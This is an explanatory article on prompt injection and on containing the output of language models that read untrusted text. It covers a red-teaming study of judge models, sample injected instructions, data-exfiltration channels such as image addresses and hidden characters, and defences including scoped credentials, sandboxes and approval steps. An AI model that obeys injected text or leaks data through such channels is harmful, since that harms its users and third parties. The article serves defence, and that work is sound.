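# Containing the output of language models that have read untrusted input

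## What does it mean to treat model output as toxic?

Treating a language model's output as toxic is a security practice for models that have read untrusted text. It means handling the output as something an attacker may have contaminated, and has nothing to do with offensive language. Assistants that run on these models now read their users' mail, search the web and look things up in company files, so much of the text they take in comes from people their users have never met. Where developers connect them to tools, the assistants can also send messages or run code.

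Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise a stranger's email about a meeting next Friday at two o'clock. Below the message, the stranger has added a line, phrased like a command from the system's operator, that tells the model to forget the summary and print a boast about a hack. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft and three colleagues used a similar email in a 2024 article for ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners. They wrote that a well-behaved model should still summarise the meeting, but some models might print the boast. The boast would at least show the worker that something was wrong. If the line had instead told the model to give the time as three o'clock, a model that obeyed would have produced an ordinary summary with the wrong time, and nothing on the screen would have shown the worker the error.

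### Instructions and data in one stream

Database programmers solved a similar problem decades ago. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with blanks in it and the values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command. Language models may never get an equivalent, as David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The developer's instruction and a stranger's email enter the model as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and the model processes them all in the same way to compute the next token.

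*Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a talk at the Black Hat security conference by Rich Harang, a security architect at the chip maker NVIDIA, gives an example that needs no attacker. A model is asked to translate a passage into German, but the passage says not to bother translating and to give the square root of 144 instead. The model could reply "12", translate the passage faithfully, or translate it and add the 12 at the end. Each is a reasonable continuation of the text. Which one the user wanted depends on where the instruction stops and the material begins, and the text doesn't specify that.

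Training provides only limited protection. Russinovich and colleagues point out that the first round of training, on raw text, takes no account of instructions. Developers add later rounds in which the model learns to follow some instructions and refuse others, but whether it does this correctly with an email nobody anticipated depends on how well it generalises. Applications also usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so an unlikely reply will eventually occur, and an attacker who fails once can send another email.

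Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow the instructions of whoever wrote it, against the intent of the developer or user. It is direct when the writer is the person whose request caused the model to run, and indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, as with the email above. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, also distinguishes direct from indirect injection, but includes accidental cases. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* gives the example of a company that hides an instruction in a job advertisement to expose machine-written applications. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction triggers it by asking a model to improve a CV. OWASP also notes that the text can be invisible to humans, as long as the model parses it. Untrusted input therefore covers any text, image or file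 that could have been written or altered by someone the affected people have no reason to trust, even if nobody can name a likely attacker.

### A test of marking the untrusted part

An obvious response is to tell the model which part of the prompt came from the stranger. Message roles look suited to this, because chat models learn in training to rank messages by role. The system message, which contains the application developer's rules, ranks first, followed by the user's message and then the results of tools such as web search. OpenAI's published specification gives tool messages no authority. The application's developer could therefore put the stranger's text in the least trusted role by presenting it as the result of a tool call that never happened.

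Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, put this idea to the test at the research organisation FAR.AI. They expected it to work. Seven models served as judges of text that an attacker controlled, in three tasks:

- marking an answer to a school mathematics problem (from the GSM8K dataset) as correct or incorrect, where the attacker wins with "correct" and no actual solution;
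- scoring a reply from 1 to 10 (MT-Bench), where the attacker wins with a 5 or more;
- choosing the better of two replies (Arena-Hard), where the attacker wins by beating a reply from OpenAI's o3-mini.

For every combination of model, task and prompt layout, an attacking model proposed a string, received its results on 20 items and tried again, for seven turns. Three attacking models each ran this search six times. Gros and Gleave then tested the best string from each search on 60 new items. Running the same search against every layout matters because a fixed list of old attacks might suit one layout better than another.

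Wrapping the text in a mock tool call made attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one. The other 30 were too noisy to show an effect in either direction. On the mathematics task, wrapping did worse in 17 of 21 comparisons. The table gives the attacks' average success rate on that task, in per cent.

| Judge model | All in one user message | Rules in system message | Mock tool result | System message, with warning | Mock tool result, with warning |
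|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 43 | 60 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71 | 75 | 97 | 65 | 94 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 66 | 91 | 36 | 28 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 57 | 91 | 52 | 85 |
| Gemma-4-26b | 48 | 26 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50 | 52 | 80 | 36 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8b | 89 | 91 | 100 | 81 | 99 |

The "warning" columns show results with an added plain statement that the candidate's text is untrusted and may try to manipulate the verdict. For GPT-5.4, the warning worked very well in the system message but not at all when the text was in a tool result. Across all three tasks, the warning clearly helped in 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in 3.

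Gros and Gleave speculate that the tool role, though the least trusted, gets more trust because tools are mostly a source of truth in training: a search result or a program's printout is usually more reliable than the user. Many of the winning strings included the claim that an earlier check had verified the answer, which a tool might report. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer a second explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained probes, small classifiers that detect a property in a model's internal state, on identical passages of ordinary web text wrapped in each of five role tags, so that the probes could learn only how the model represents the tag. When they applied the probes to other text, they found that the model internally represents an injected passage as having the role it imitates. Text in a user's style kept 76 to 88 per cent of its "Userness" inside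 tool tags, and its "Toolness" stayed under 20 per cent. If this is right, the model identifies a text's role largely by its style, which is controlled by the stranger who wrote it.

The FAR.AI paper lists several limits to its result. Each attack was one fixed string that had to work on every question. The models ran in their default settings, most of them without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with a medium reasoning setting, success against the wrapped layout was 27 per cent, far below the 97 in the table, though they did not search for new attacks suited to that setting. Judging is also a different task from reading mail, and a closer imitation of the tools that models see in training might work better. The experiment does show that a developer who marks untrusted text by the officially least trusted route can end up worse off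 without noticing, and that the gain from a written warning varies from model to model. This does not prove that marking is useless, but it is too little assurance to base a security boundary on.

### The recommendation

If the developer can't tell from the prompt or the output whether a stranger has steered the model, they have to design for the case where one has.

Once untrusted input is in the model's context, everything the model produces is toxic output, and the system handles it as if an attacker might have written it. This applies to a polite two-line summary as much as to a shell command, and also to the arguments the model fills in when it calls a tool. The system doesn't trust output more for looking harmless, since a competent attacker would make it look that way.

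The output's effects stay with the user who prompted it or within a trusted group, a defined set of people who accept that output prompted by one of them may affect the others. This is called containment, which means limiting who can receive an output and who it can affect, regardless of its content. In the email example, the summary may appear on the worker's own screen, but it should not go automatically into a colleague's inbox, a customer's record or an index that other people's assistants search. Each of these places is a sink, a point where output takes effect, and the developer has to work out who could be affected at each one. The worker may still arrive at the meeting an hour late, because containment limits how far an attack spreads but does not protect the first reader.

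Either part is weak without the other. A system that distrusts its output and still posts it to the whole company has gained a label. A system that keeps some output with the prompting user, but exempts whatever looks clean, has put its trust back in the appearance of the text. (How software can carry such labels is an engineering problem of its own.)

### Validation and containment

The more common advice is to check the model's output as a careful programmer checks what users type into a form. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, the standard statement of this advice, tells developers to treat the model as any other user and to validate its responses before they reach other parts of the system. It also tells them to encode output for the place where it will appear, so that a browser displays a script instead of running it, and to use parameterised queries for all database operations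 that involve model output. This is good advice, and containment does not replace it. Output that flows unchecked into a command line can give an attacker control of the machine, even if there are rules about who may see that output.

Validating model output means checking whether it is well formed, while containing it means working out who gets hurt if it is malicious. Output can pass the first check and fail the second. The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives an example in *Principles for coding securely with LLMs*, where an assistant has a tool that takes a user ID and looks up that user's past messages. Suppose a stranger's text leads the model to call the tool with some other customer's ID. The ID is real and in the right format, the database query is parameterised, and the reply is properly encoded for the screen. Every validation step passes, and the assistant shows one customer's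 private messages to another.

Goedecke's remedy is to remove the argument that specifies a user, so that the tool can fetch only the messages of whoever is using the assistant. Nobody then has to judge whether a given call is suspicious. If developers scope their tools like this, he writes, the worst a user can do is leak or delete their own data. For tools that necessarily affect other people, such as those that send messages or move money, he wants either the user to approve the action by hand or a guarantee that no other user can contribute to the prompt.

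The two approaches sometimes overlap. An image reference is legitimate formatting, but when a browser displays the image, it sends a request to the image's address, and an attacker can have private data written into that address. In April 2023, the developer Simon Willison proposed that assistants should output only links that match an approved list of sites, with similarly tight control over images. A program enforces this by inspecting the output, as any validator does, but it is also a form of containment because it checks who will receive the data.

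### Where the recommendation comes from

The clearest source for the rule that model output inherits distrust from its input is *From Prompts to Pwns*, a set of Black Hat slides by Lynch and Harang (2025) of NVIDIA's security staff. They describe a "universal antipattern", a common design that reliably causes trouble, in three steps: untrusted input enters a system; something an adversary can manipulate, such as a language model, parses or alters it; and the result goes to a tool or plugin that acts on it. An email assistant that can also send email fits this pattern. Their principles include assuming that prompt injection will happen and that data, "once tainted", stays untrusted for good. They would have developers accept some risk of misinformation and reduce it with citations and user education. They argue that the serious danger lies in the tools, where they want developers to track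 data from untrusted sources through the system and require more human approval as it gets closer to a sensitive action.

Harang had already said much of this in his talk the year before. He told developers to treat model output as something an attacker controls, and defined an attacker as anyone who can get their content into a prompt. For assistants that look up documents before they answer, that includes everyone who can add a document. He also advised building whatever receives the output as though it faced the open internet. Both talks draw on the work of a team that tests and attacks real systems, and they describe actual flaws, including several that let attackers run their own code. The talks are good evidence that the pattern is common and dangerous, but they do not measure how much safer a system becomes when its builders follow the advice.

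The NCSC post gives a reason to expect the problem to last. David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. The stranger cannot read the worker's mailbox, but can trick the email assistant into reading it for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers should stop hoping for a fix and instead reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do. To estimate the damage, they should ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. The safeguards that count are then those that do not depend on a model, including the rule that a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. If the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be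 a poor use for a language model.

David C gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs, where an applicant hides a line of text telling the model to approve the application. "Approve" is one of the answers the recruiter asked for, so a filter on the form of the answer would let it through. Because his argument depends on how the models work, he says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. OWASP says it is unclear whether a fool-proof method of prevention exists.

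The ACM Queue article comes closest to ranking containment above the alternatives. After discussing better training, firmer system prompts, and filters on input and output, Russinovich and colleagues call data-classification procedures the most reliable way to manage indirect prompt injection. These procedures label data by sensitivity and control access at both ends of the model, so that sensitive data cannot reach people with no right to it. The paper they cite for this does not exist. They disclose that Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the reference and that its link leads to a paper on astrophysics. The ranking is therefore the opinion of four experienced Microsoft researchers and security staff, and the article offers no study to support it. It is also narrower than the recommendation here, because controls on sensitive data would not stop a false meeting time from reaching a colleague's calendar.

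None of the three states the rule about effects quite as it is given above. Goedecke's advice on scoping tools comes closest, and he offers it as a programmer's working principle. The word "toxic" has no identifiable author. Lynch and Harang write "tainted", which means the same thing here.

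## Whom does containment protect, and from what?

Containment protects different people depending on who wrote the malicious text. In the email example, suppose the office worker's assistant can read her mailbox and files, send messages from her account and edit a calendar shared with colleagues. The malicious text could come from the worker herself, an outsider or a colleague in her trusted group. A model can also produce a harmful output by mistake, without any malicious text. The table assumes full containment, meaning that the output reaches only the prompting user or her group and changes nothing that belongs to anyone else.

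| Source of the trouble | Who suffers without containment | What containment blocks | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompting user | Other users, and whoever runs the application | Effects on other people and access to their data | The author gets the output she asked for |
| An outsider | The prompting user, and anyone her assistant can reach | Harm to third parties, and theft of the user's data if no outward channel stays open | False output deceives the user, or she loses her own files |
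| A member of the trusted group | The other members, and people outside the group | Effects outside the group | Harm to the other members, who agreed to accept the risk |
| Nobody (the model errs) | Anyone who receives the output or owns what it changes | The spread of errors from runs that read untrusted input | Errors that affect the user herself, and all errors from runs that read only trusted text |

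### When the prompting user is the attacker

A user who injects instructions into her own contained session mostly affects herself. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* makes this point about simple chat applications, which involve only the user and the application. The application may add text to the user's query, and the model's reply goes back to the user. An injection can only alter that reply. The user usually wrote the injection, as with a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get a model past its restrictions), so its impact is "reflected back to them" and other users notice nothing.

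This works even if no one detects the attack, because the model's output goes only to the person who typed the prompt. Full containment applies the same restriction to an application with more tools. The worker can make her assistant give false information about a meeting, but only she will read it.

Sending the reply only to the person who typed the prompt works only if the assistant has no more authority than that person. With the message-lookup tool in Goedecke's example, a hostile user could read another customer's messages. His remedy of limiting the tool to the current user's messages closes this gap. The code-hosting company GitHub applies a similar test to its MCP server, which lets an AI application act on GitHub with the user's own credentials (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools). GitHub's undated bounty rules set out the flaws it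 pays outside researchers to report. Under these rules, a flaw in the MCP server counts only if the server returns data or performs an action that the user's access token should not allow.

NVIDIA's point no longer holds when an application answers from a shared store of text, because an attacker who can write to the store can change the answers other users get. Containment also controls only what the software does, so a user who tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions can still read them and use them elsewhere.

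### When an outsider is the attacker

When the malicious text comes from an outsider, the victim is the user who prompted the assistant. The assistant acts with her permissions, so whoever steers it can use them. In a July 2025 article on its defences, Microsoft divides the possible harm into theft of the user's data and actions the user did not intend.

Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that takes an unintended action by sending phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's own account. Containment protects the colleagues here by preventing the assistant from writing to them once it has read untrusted text.

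Protecting the user's own data is harder, because one open channel is enough to lose it. Microsoft lists four kinds:

- an image with the data written into its address, which needs no click;
- a link of the same sort, which the user has to click;
- a tool that writes to a place the attacker can read, such as a public code repository;
- a covert channel, where the attacker can observe whether the assistant called some tool, and so learns a single bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

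A single bit is not much, but an attacker who can repeat the trick gets more.

An attacker who only wants to do damage needs none of these channels, because nothing has to be sent back. If a stranger's email leads the assistant to delete the worker's files, containment permits the deletion because it affects only the person who prompted the model. Ordinary access controls permit it too, because she is entitled to delete her own files. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents (models that call tools on their own to carry out a task), warns that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions someone has authorised. Containment also permits the false meeting time, and would permit a false account number in the summary of an invoice.

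Containment confines an attack to the user who prompted the assistant. If that user wrote the malicious text, containment protects other people's data and files almost completely. If an outsider wrote it, the user is the victim, and containment mainly keeps the attack from reaching anyone else. A developer who wants to protect that user too needs separate measures, such as keeping backups or asking her before the assistant deletes anything.

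### Receiving an output and being changed by it

Containment needs two boundaries, one limiting who may receive the output and another limiting whose state the output may change. "State" means anything a system keeps, such as files, calendar entries, account settings or an assistant's stored memories.

An attack can cross one boundary without crossing the other. An image that sends the worker's data to a stranger's server changes nothing in her files or anyone else's. An injected command that deletes a colleague's calendar entry sends no text to the colleague or the attacker. Allowing messages only to approved addresses therefore does not protect the calendar, and making the calendar read-only does not stop the image from leaking data.

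Some actions both send a message and change state. An email to a colleague delivers text to her and also adds something to her inbox, which her own assistant may read later. A covert channel turns a change of state into a message to an outsider who can observe the change. Suppose a worker's assistant may edit only her own calendar, but people outside the company can see when she is busy. Each entry changes only her state, but injected text could still cause the assistant to encode information in the pattern of busy hours. To decide whether a write is contained, the developer has to work out who can see the result as well as who owns it.

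### Colleagues and honest mistakes

Containment keeps an attack from leaving a trusted group. It does not stop one member from attacking another, since the members have accepted that risk. GitHub's rules for its coding agent set this boundary at the code repository. Anyone with permission to assign issues (tasks and bug reports) in a repository can assign one to the agent, which then works with that repository's access. GitHub calls this "the intended model" and pays nothing for a report that a collaborator can direct the agent, or that an issue's text steers it within its own repository. It will consider a report that the agent reached another repository, or a secret or network resource outside its own.

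GitHub also adds a safeguard inside the boundary. The agent proposes its changes for a human to review, and a report qualifies if the changes get into a protected branch, a guarded version of the code, without the required review. Containment alone would not give the other collaborators this protection. They need it even if they trust each other completely, because each member is exposed to risk from everything the others' assistants read, and an honest member can assign the agent an issue that a stranger wrote.

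Containment also limits a model's mistakes, which can spread in the same way as an attack. If the assistant misreads a date, the wrong date reaches the worker but not her whole team. Mistakes are easier to contain in one respect, since nobody is searching for the one channel that the developer forgot. However, containment applies only to output produced with untrusted input in the context. An assistant that has read only the company's own handbook can still invent a rule, and because its output is not toxic as defined here, that rule may go to everyone. A developer who worries about such errors needs another check for them.

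### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, addressed data theft by warning users against combining three things in an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions that lead an agent with all three to find the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

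The trifecta concerns who may receive output, and it applies when an outsider steals the user's data. This attack is common, and Willison lists 17 reports of it against named products between April 2023 and June 2025. He writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. Those fixes limited who could receive output but did not make the models harder to steer.

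Willison's warning about the trifecta concerns theft, but an agent that avoids the trifecta can still do other harm. If the worker's assistant has no outward channel, a stranger's email can still lead it to delete her files or give her the wrong details about a meeting. If it has an outward channel but no private data, it can still send phishing links to her colleagues. In the same post, Willison quotes a broader principle from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, developers should make it impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. This would also cover changes of state, such as deleting files.

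The trifecta is a poor guide to the other three cases. Willison addresses users whose own data needs protecting, whereas a hostile user reads another customer's records on her own screen. A developer could count that user's prompt as the untrusted content and her screen as the outward channel, but few people checking a list of an agent's tools would think of either. A colleague's document counts as untrusted content only if somebody considers the colleague a possible attacker, and the trifecta does not cover mistakes at all.

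### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens its third element. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants the agent's actions approved by a human or checked in some other reliable way. The agent can also start a new session with an empty context, which removes the untrusted text. Meta offers this as a rule to follow until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

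Property C covers both boundaries, so the rule applies to deleting the worker's files, which the trifecta leaves out. The rule is stricter than containment here, because an agent with A and B but not C cannot delete anything without approval, even if the user owns it.

In its email example, Meta suggests restricting C to stop an assistant from forwarding the user's inbox to an attacker. The assistant could then send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft. A list of trusted recipients keeps the inbox away from the attacker, but it does not protect the recipients, who could receive the attacker's phishing link from a friend's address. The user trusts these people with her data, but they have not necessarily agreed to receive whatever a stranger can make her assistant write. Human review addresses both problems, provided the reviewer reads the draft.

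The combination of A and C is also less safe than Meta suggests. Meta claims that prompt injection of an agent with no access to sensitive data or systems will have "no meaningful impact". This is plausible for one of Meta's examples, a test environment where there is nobody to harm, but less convincing for the other, a research assistant that fills in web forms and sends requests to arbitrary addresses. An attacker could use such an agent to post spam or file a false complaint about someone without touching any private data. A developer could interpret "sensitive systems" broadly enough to rule this out, but then the agent could fill in very few forms. Meta does list the spread of spam among the threats that its rule does not address. The user's own prompt is also at risk, because the agent has read it and can send it anywhere. Meta advises telling the user how the agent might share her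 data.

An agent with B and C must keep out untrustworthy input, for instance by reading mail only from close friends. This does not stop a malicious friend, or someone who has taken over a friend's account, from attacking an agent that has private data and the power to act on it. A hostile user prompting the agent poses the same threat if the agent has more access than the user does. Meta also says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes and hallucinations, and it classes misinformation in the agent's reply as a less serious result of injection. The rule therefore does not prevent the false meeting time either.

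The number of people an attack can hurt depends largely on whose files the agent can edit. Neither rule distinguishes an agent that can edit only its user's files from one that can edit everyone's, so a developer who follows the Rule of Two still has to check this for each tool.

### What vendors count as a vulnerability

Vendors have to make a similar distinction when they decide which reports of prompt injection to pay for. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, generally pays nothing for injections that "do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker". Microsoft used the same wording in a programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot that ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026.

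Microsoft's undated severity table covers injections that reach someone else. It rates them Critical, the highest rating, if an attacker can "exfiltrate another user's data or perform privileged actions on behalf of another user" without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim has to click at least once. The table covers both boundaries, since it treats stealing data and acting in someone's name as equally severe. In the Copilot programme, a Critical report in the category that includes prompt injection normally earns up to $8,000. Andrew Paverd of Microsoft explained the reasoning on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024), saying that the company deals with harm to other users immediately, while an injection that only makes the AI behave a little differently may not qualify for a reward.

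OpenAI (2026) drew much the same line when it launched a bounty programme for safety problems on 25 March. The programme accepts cases in which an attacker's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and trick it into taking a harmful action or leaking the user's sensitive information. Jailbreaks are out of scope. Reports of users getting at data or functions beyond their own permissions go to OpenAI's separate security programme. A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify as reliable. That may be a sensible threshold for paying rewards, but an attacker who can send a hundred emails could succeed with a much lower rate.

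Google started a dedicated bug bounty programme for AI flaws in 2025. Its most serious category covers attacks that "modify the state of the victim's account or data" and clearly harm security, according to the launch wording quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Data exfiltration is a separate category. heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* reports that making the model hallucinate is not enough to qualify. An earlier version of the criteria, from Google (2023), was more explicit about self-inflicted cases and excluded misleading or incorrect content generated "in your own session".

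These rules show what companies will pay to hear about, which is not always what does harm. Microsoft also excludes weaknesses for which it is already investigating a broad fix, and GitHub introduces its exclusions by saying it knows about injection techniques. Some exclusions may mean only that another report would add nothing.

The vendors consider harm to anyone other than the attacker, whereas containment protects everyone other than the prompting user. These are the same people when the prompting user is the attacker, but not when a stranger's email leads the assistant to delete the worker's files. Containment has then worked as designed, because only the worker has lost anything, but the vendor still has a vulnerability to fix, because she isn't the attacker. If the email only changes the time in a summary, the vendors mostly don't count that as a vulnerability. Microsoft's 2025 article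 notes that untrusted text often influences a model's output with no security impact on the user, and GitHub pays nothing for a report that shows only such influence.

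## How is output kept to the user who prompted it?

Developers keep output to the user who prompted it mainly by applying ordinary access control at each sink. An application's sinks determine which controls it needs, so the developer starts by listing the sinks.

Suppose the office worker's email assistant can read her mail, summarise it, draft replies, file messages in folders and send mail. Its developer chose the quickest setup and connected it to the company's mail server through a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program. This account can open every mailbox. The assistant keeps one memory for all employees, opens attachments by running code on a server with internet access, and shows its answers in a browser.

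| Sink | Who it can reach at first | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox searches | Every employee, since the assistant can open their mail | The worker's own credentials |
| Folders | The worker, and colleagues who share a folder with her | Credentials for her own folders only |
| The assistant's memory | Every employee whose session reads it | Separate state for each user |
| Code that opens attachments | Any server on the internet | A sandbox with no network |
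| Text on the screen | The worker | None, since she prompted it |
| Images and links on the screen | Whoever runs the server they point to | Limits on what the screen loads |
| Drafts | The worker, until she sends one | None until then |
| Sent mail | Anyone with an address | Drafts in place of sending, or approval |

### The worker's own credentials

The developer first retires the service account. The worker signs in, and the mail server gives the assistant a token that lets it act only for her. A request for the finance director's mail now fails, whether the worker typed it or a stranger's email led the model to make it.

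*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) works through the design of a similar email and calendar assistant. It treats the user's rights as the upper limit on the assistant's permissions and advises developers to grant only those the task requires. For instance, an assistant that only summarises mail needs no permission to delete it.

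*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of authorisation in systems of several agents, lists requirements for a delegated credential. Each delegation can only narrow the permissions it passes on. The token must expire quickly and work only for the program that received it, so that a thief cannot use it elsewhere. The company must be able to revoke it and trace every privileged action back to whoever delegated the authority. The study gives most weight to the requirement that infrastructure outside the model decides each request, because a hijacked model that controlled access would grant it. In the email example, the mail server has to check the token, because a system prompt telling the model to open only the worker's mail does not meet this requirement.

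Delegated credentials close the mailbox sink, and they close the folder sink if the token excludes folders that the worker shares. The developer also has to stop the filing tool from creating mail rules, since a rule that forwards the worker's future mail to an outside address would send messages without using the send tool.

This control depends on the user's own access rights being reasonably narrow. In many companies they are not, and an employee can open thousands of files she has never looked at. Microsoft 365 Copilot customers can restrict the assistant further by labelling sensitive files and setting a policy that stops it from summarising them.

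Agents that people install on their own computers are at the other extreme. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of such programs' source code, explains that agents like OpenClaw run with the full privileges of the user who launches them. They can run shell commands, read and write any of her files, send messages and use her stored passwords. Every stage of the program has the same privileges, so no internal boundary stops a fault in one component from affecting the rest.

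### Separate state for each user

Credentials identify who started a session, but they do not help if another user's text gets into it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, using a smart-home agent shared by an owner and a guest. The guest may leave messages, but only the owner may open the front door. In one test, the agent's context contained both the owner's request to read out messages and the guest's demand to open the door. The agent used SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to resist injected instructions, but Ji and colleagues report that the attack remained practical, though they give no success rate for it.

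Their own system, SEAGENT, monitors an agent's tool calls and enforces rules about them. When several people use it, it keeps a separate state for each user $u$:

$$S_u = (C_u, T_u, R_u, G_u, M_u)$$

- $C_u$ is the context, which includes only prompts and responses from sessions that $u$ started.
- $T_u$ is the set of actions the agents take for $u$, meaning tool calls and messages to other agents.
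- $R_u$ is the set of tool responses associated with $u$.
- $G_u$ is a graph of the information flows in $u$'s session, showing which tools, databases and agents have passed data to which.
- $M_u$ is the memory, which holds $u$'s earlier queries and the tool results from $u$'s history.

Ji and colleagues claim that this guarantees non-interference, meaning that nothing one user does can affect another user's state. They argue that this holds because the model produces $T_u$ and $R_u$ from $C_u$ and $M_u$ alone, and SEAGENT builds $G_u$ from $T_u$ and $M_u$ alone.

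Elsewhere in the paper, Ji and colleagues define an agent as a function of its context and of what its tools and databases return, but the argument omits the second input. The tools and databases belong to the whole system, and the tuple above does not divide them between users. When the guest leaves a message and the owner's agent reads it, the guest's words enter the owner's context as a tool result, even though SEAGENT has kept the two states apart. Non-interference therefore holds only if no tool or database carries text from one user to another.

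SEAGENT has separate rules for text that arrives through tools. One rule blocks any tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity once unfiltered content from an external tool has flowed towards that tool. Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded in their benchmark tests of indirect injection, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputies. They write no rule for direct injection by a hostile user and rely on isolation instead, so the case for isolation depends mostly on the argument above.

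For the email assistant, the developer stores each employee's conversations, memory, temporary files and open tool sessions under that employee's identity, which closes the memory sink. SEAGENT also limits how memory can change. It clears the agent's context after each round of work, and a second model then picks the stored entries the next request needs. That model returns only the entries' index numbers, so it cannot write new text into the memory. An old entry may still contain a stranger's instructions, but only that employee's own sessions can retrieve it.

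Isolation depends on the developer finding every shared store, including caches and search indexes. The mail system remains a shared channel because it exists to carry text from other people to the worker.

### A sandbox with no network

A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can use only the files and connections the developer provides. The safest default is no network connection. Without one, if an attachment leads the assistant to run hostile code, that code can read the attachment but cannot send its contents anywhere.

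Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest limiting the commands inside the sandbox. For example, they would replace *find*, a standard command for locating files that can also run a program on each file it finds, with a tool that only searches. In another of their examples, an agent queries a company's databases and analyses the results in Python. A sandbox keeps the agent's code away from outside servers, but data can still leak through the charts and answers the agent returns. In the email example, those results go to the worker's screen, which needs its own limits.

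OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a network restriction of this kind, which OpenAI considers unnecessary for most ChatGPT users. Lockdown Mode limits web browsing to cached pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and switches off features for which OpenAI cannot give strong guarantees. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, these features include agent mode and deep research, and hostile text in a cached page can still influence the answer. The article also quotes OpenAI's warning that data may still escape through apps the user has enabled, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques.

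The warning about apps applies to the email assistant. A sandbox is enough only if everything that can make a request is inside it, but the mail tool has to reach the mail server and the worker's browser has to reach the web. The sandbox closes one sink, the code that opens attachments, but leaves the mail tool and the browser open.

### Limits on what the screen loads

After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through image addresses, Microsoft blocked the technique with a fixed rule that does not depend on detecting the injection. The company took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

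The developer of the email assistant can display answers as plain text, load no remote images and make a link clickable only if it matches an approved list. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, requires that the sites on that list not let an attacker recover the data, even from their server logs or from the referrer header, in which a browser reports the page a visitor came from. A famous site can fail this test if any member can see who has visited a page and with what address.

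The same limits have to cover everything that loads automatically, including link previews, fonts and embedded pages, and they have to apply everywhere the output appears. If the browser blocks remote images but the phone app loads them, data can still leak through the app.

Users can also leak data themselves by copying and pasting it. Willison imagines an answer that persuades the user to copy scrambled text containing her private data and paste it into a stranger's website. Limiting links or images doesn't prevent this. He is usually sceptical of using models to detect attacks, but suggests that an overcautious warning might help here, since a false alarm would do little harm.

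### Drafts and approval

The assistant can still send mail, so the developer can replace the send tool with one that saves a draft. Removing the send permission from the assistant's token means the restriction doesn't depend on the model. Microsoft uses this design in Outlook, where Copilot writes the text but the user has to approve and send the email.

A draft stays in the worker's own space until she acts on it. This control works only if she reads the draft and can see everything in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could hide private data in a reply by encoding it in non-printing characters, which even a careful reader would miss. The mail program should therefore strip such characters before it shows the draft, and it should display every recipient, including blind copies.

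Some useful actions, such as accepting a meeting or moving a message to a shared folder, can't be saved as drafts. For these, a program outside the model can hold the action, show the worker exactly what will happen and wait for her approval. It should do this for every action that affects anything outside her own space. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would require approval even for email within the company, since an attacker could have the assistant ask a co-worker to approve a risky action or ignore a security alert. They note that reviewing an email is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder by voice or on a watch. Approval also depends on the worker's attention, which declines as she gets more prompts.

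Even with all these controls, a stranger's email can mislead the worker or cause the assistant to delete or hide her messages. The harm is limited to her unless she passes the result on. The developer can reduce that harm by letting the assistant move messages to the trash but not empty the trash.

### Whose permissions should the assistant have?

The assistant described so far runs with the permissions of the user who prompted it. Under David C's rule, its privileges instead drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. He credits the rule to a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. He argues that if a company would not give a random outsider access to its tools, it should not give that access to a model that is reading the outsider's email.

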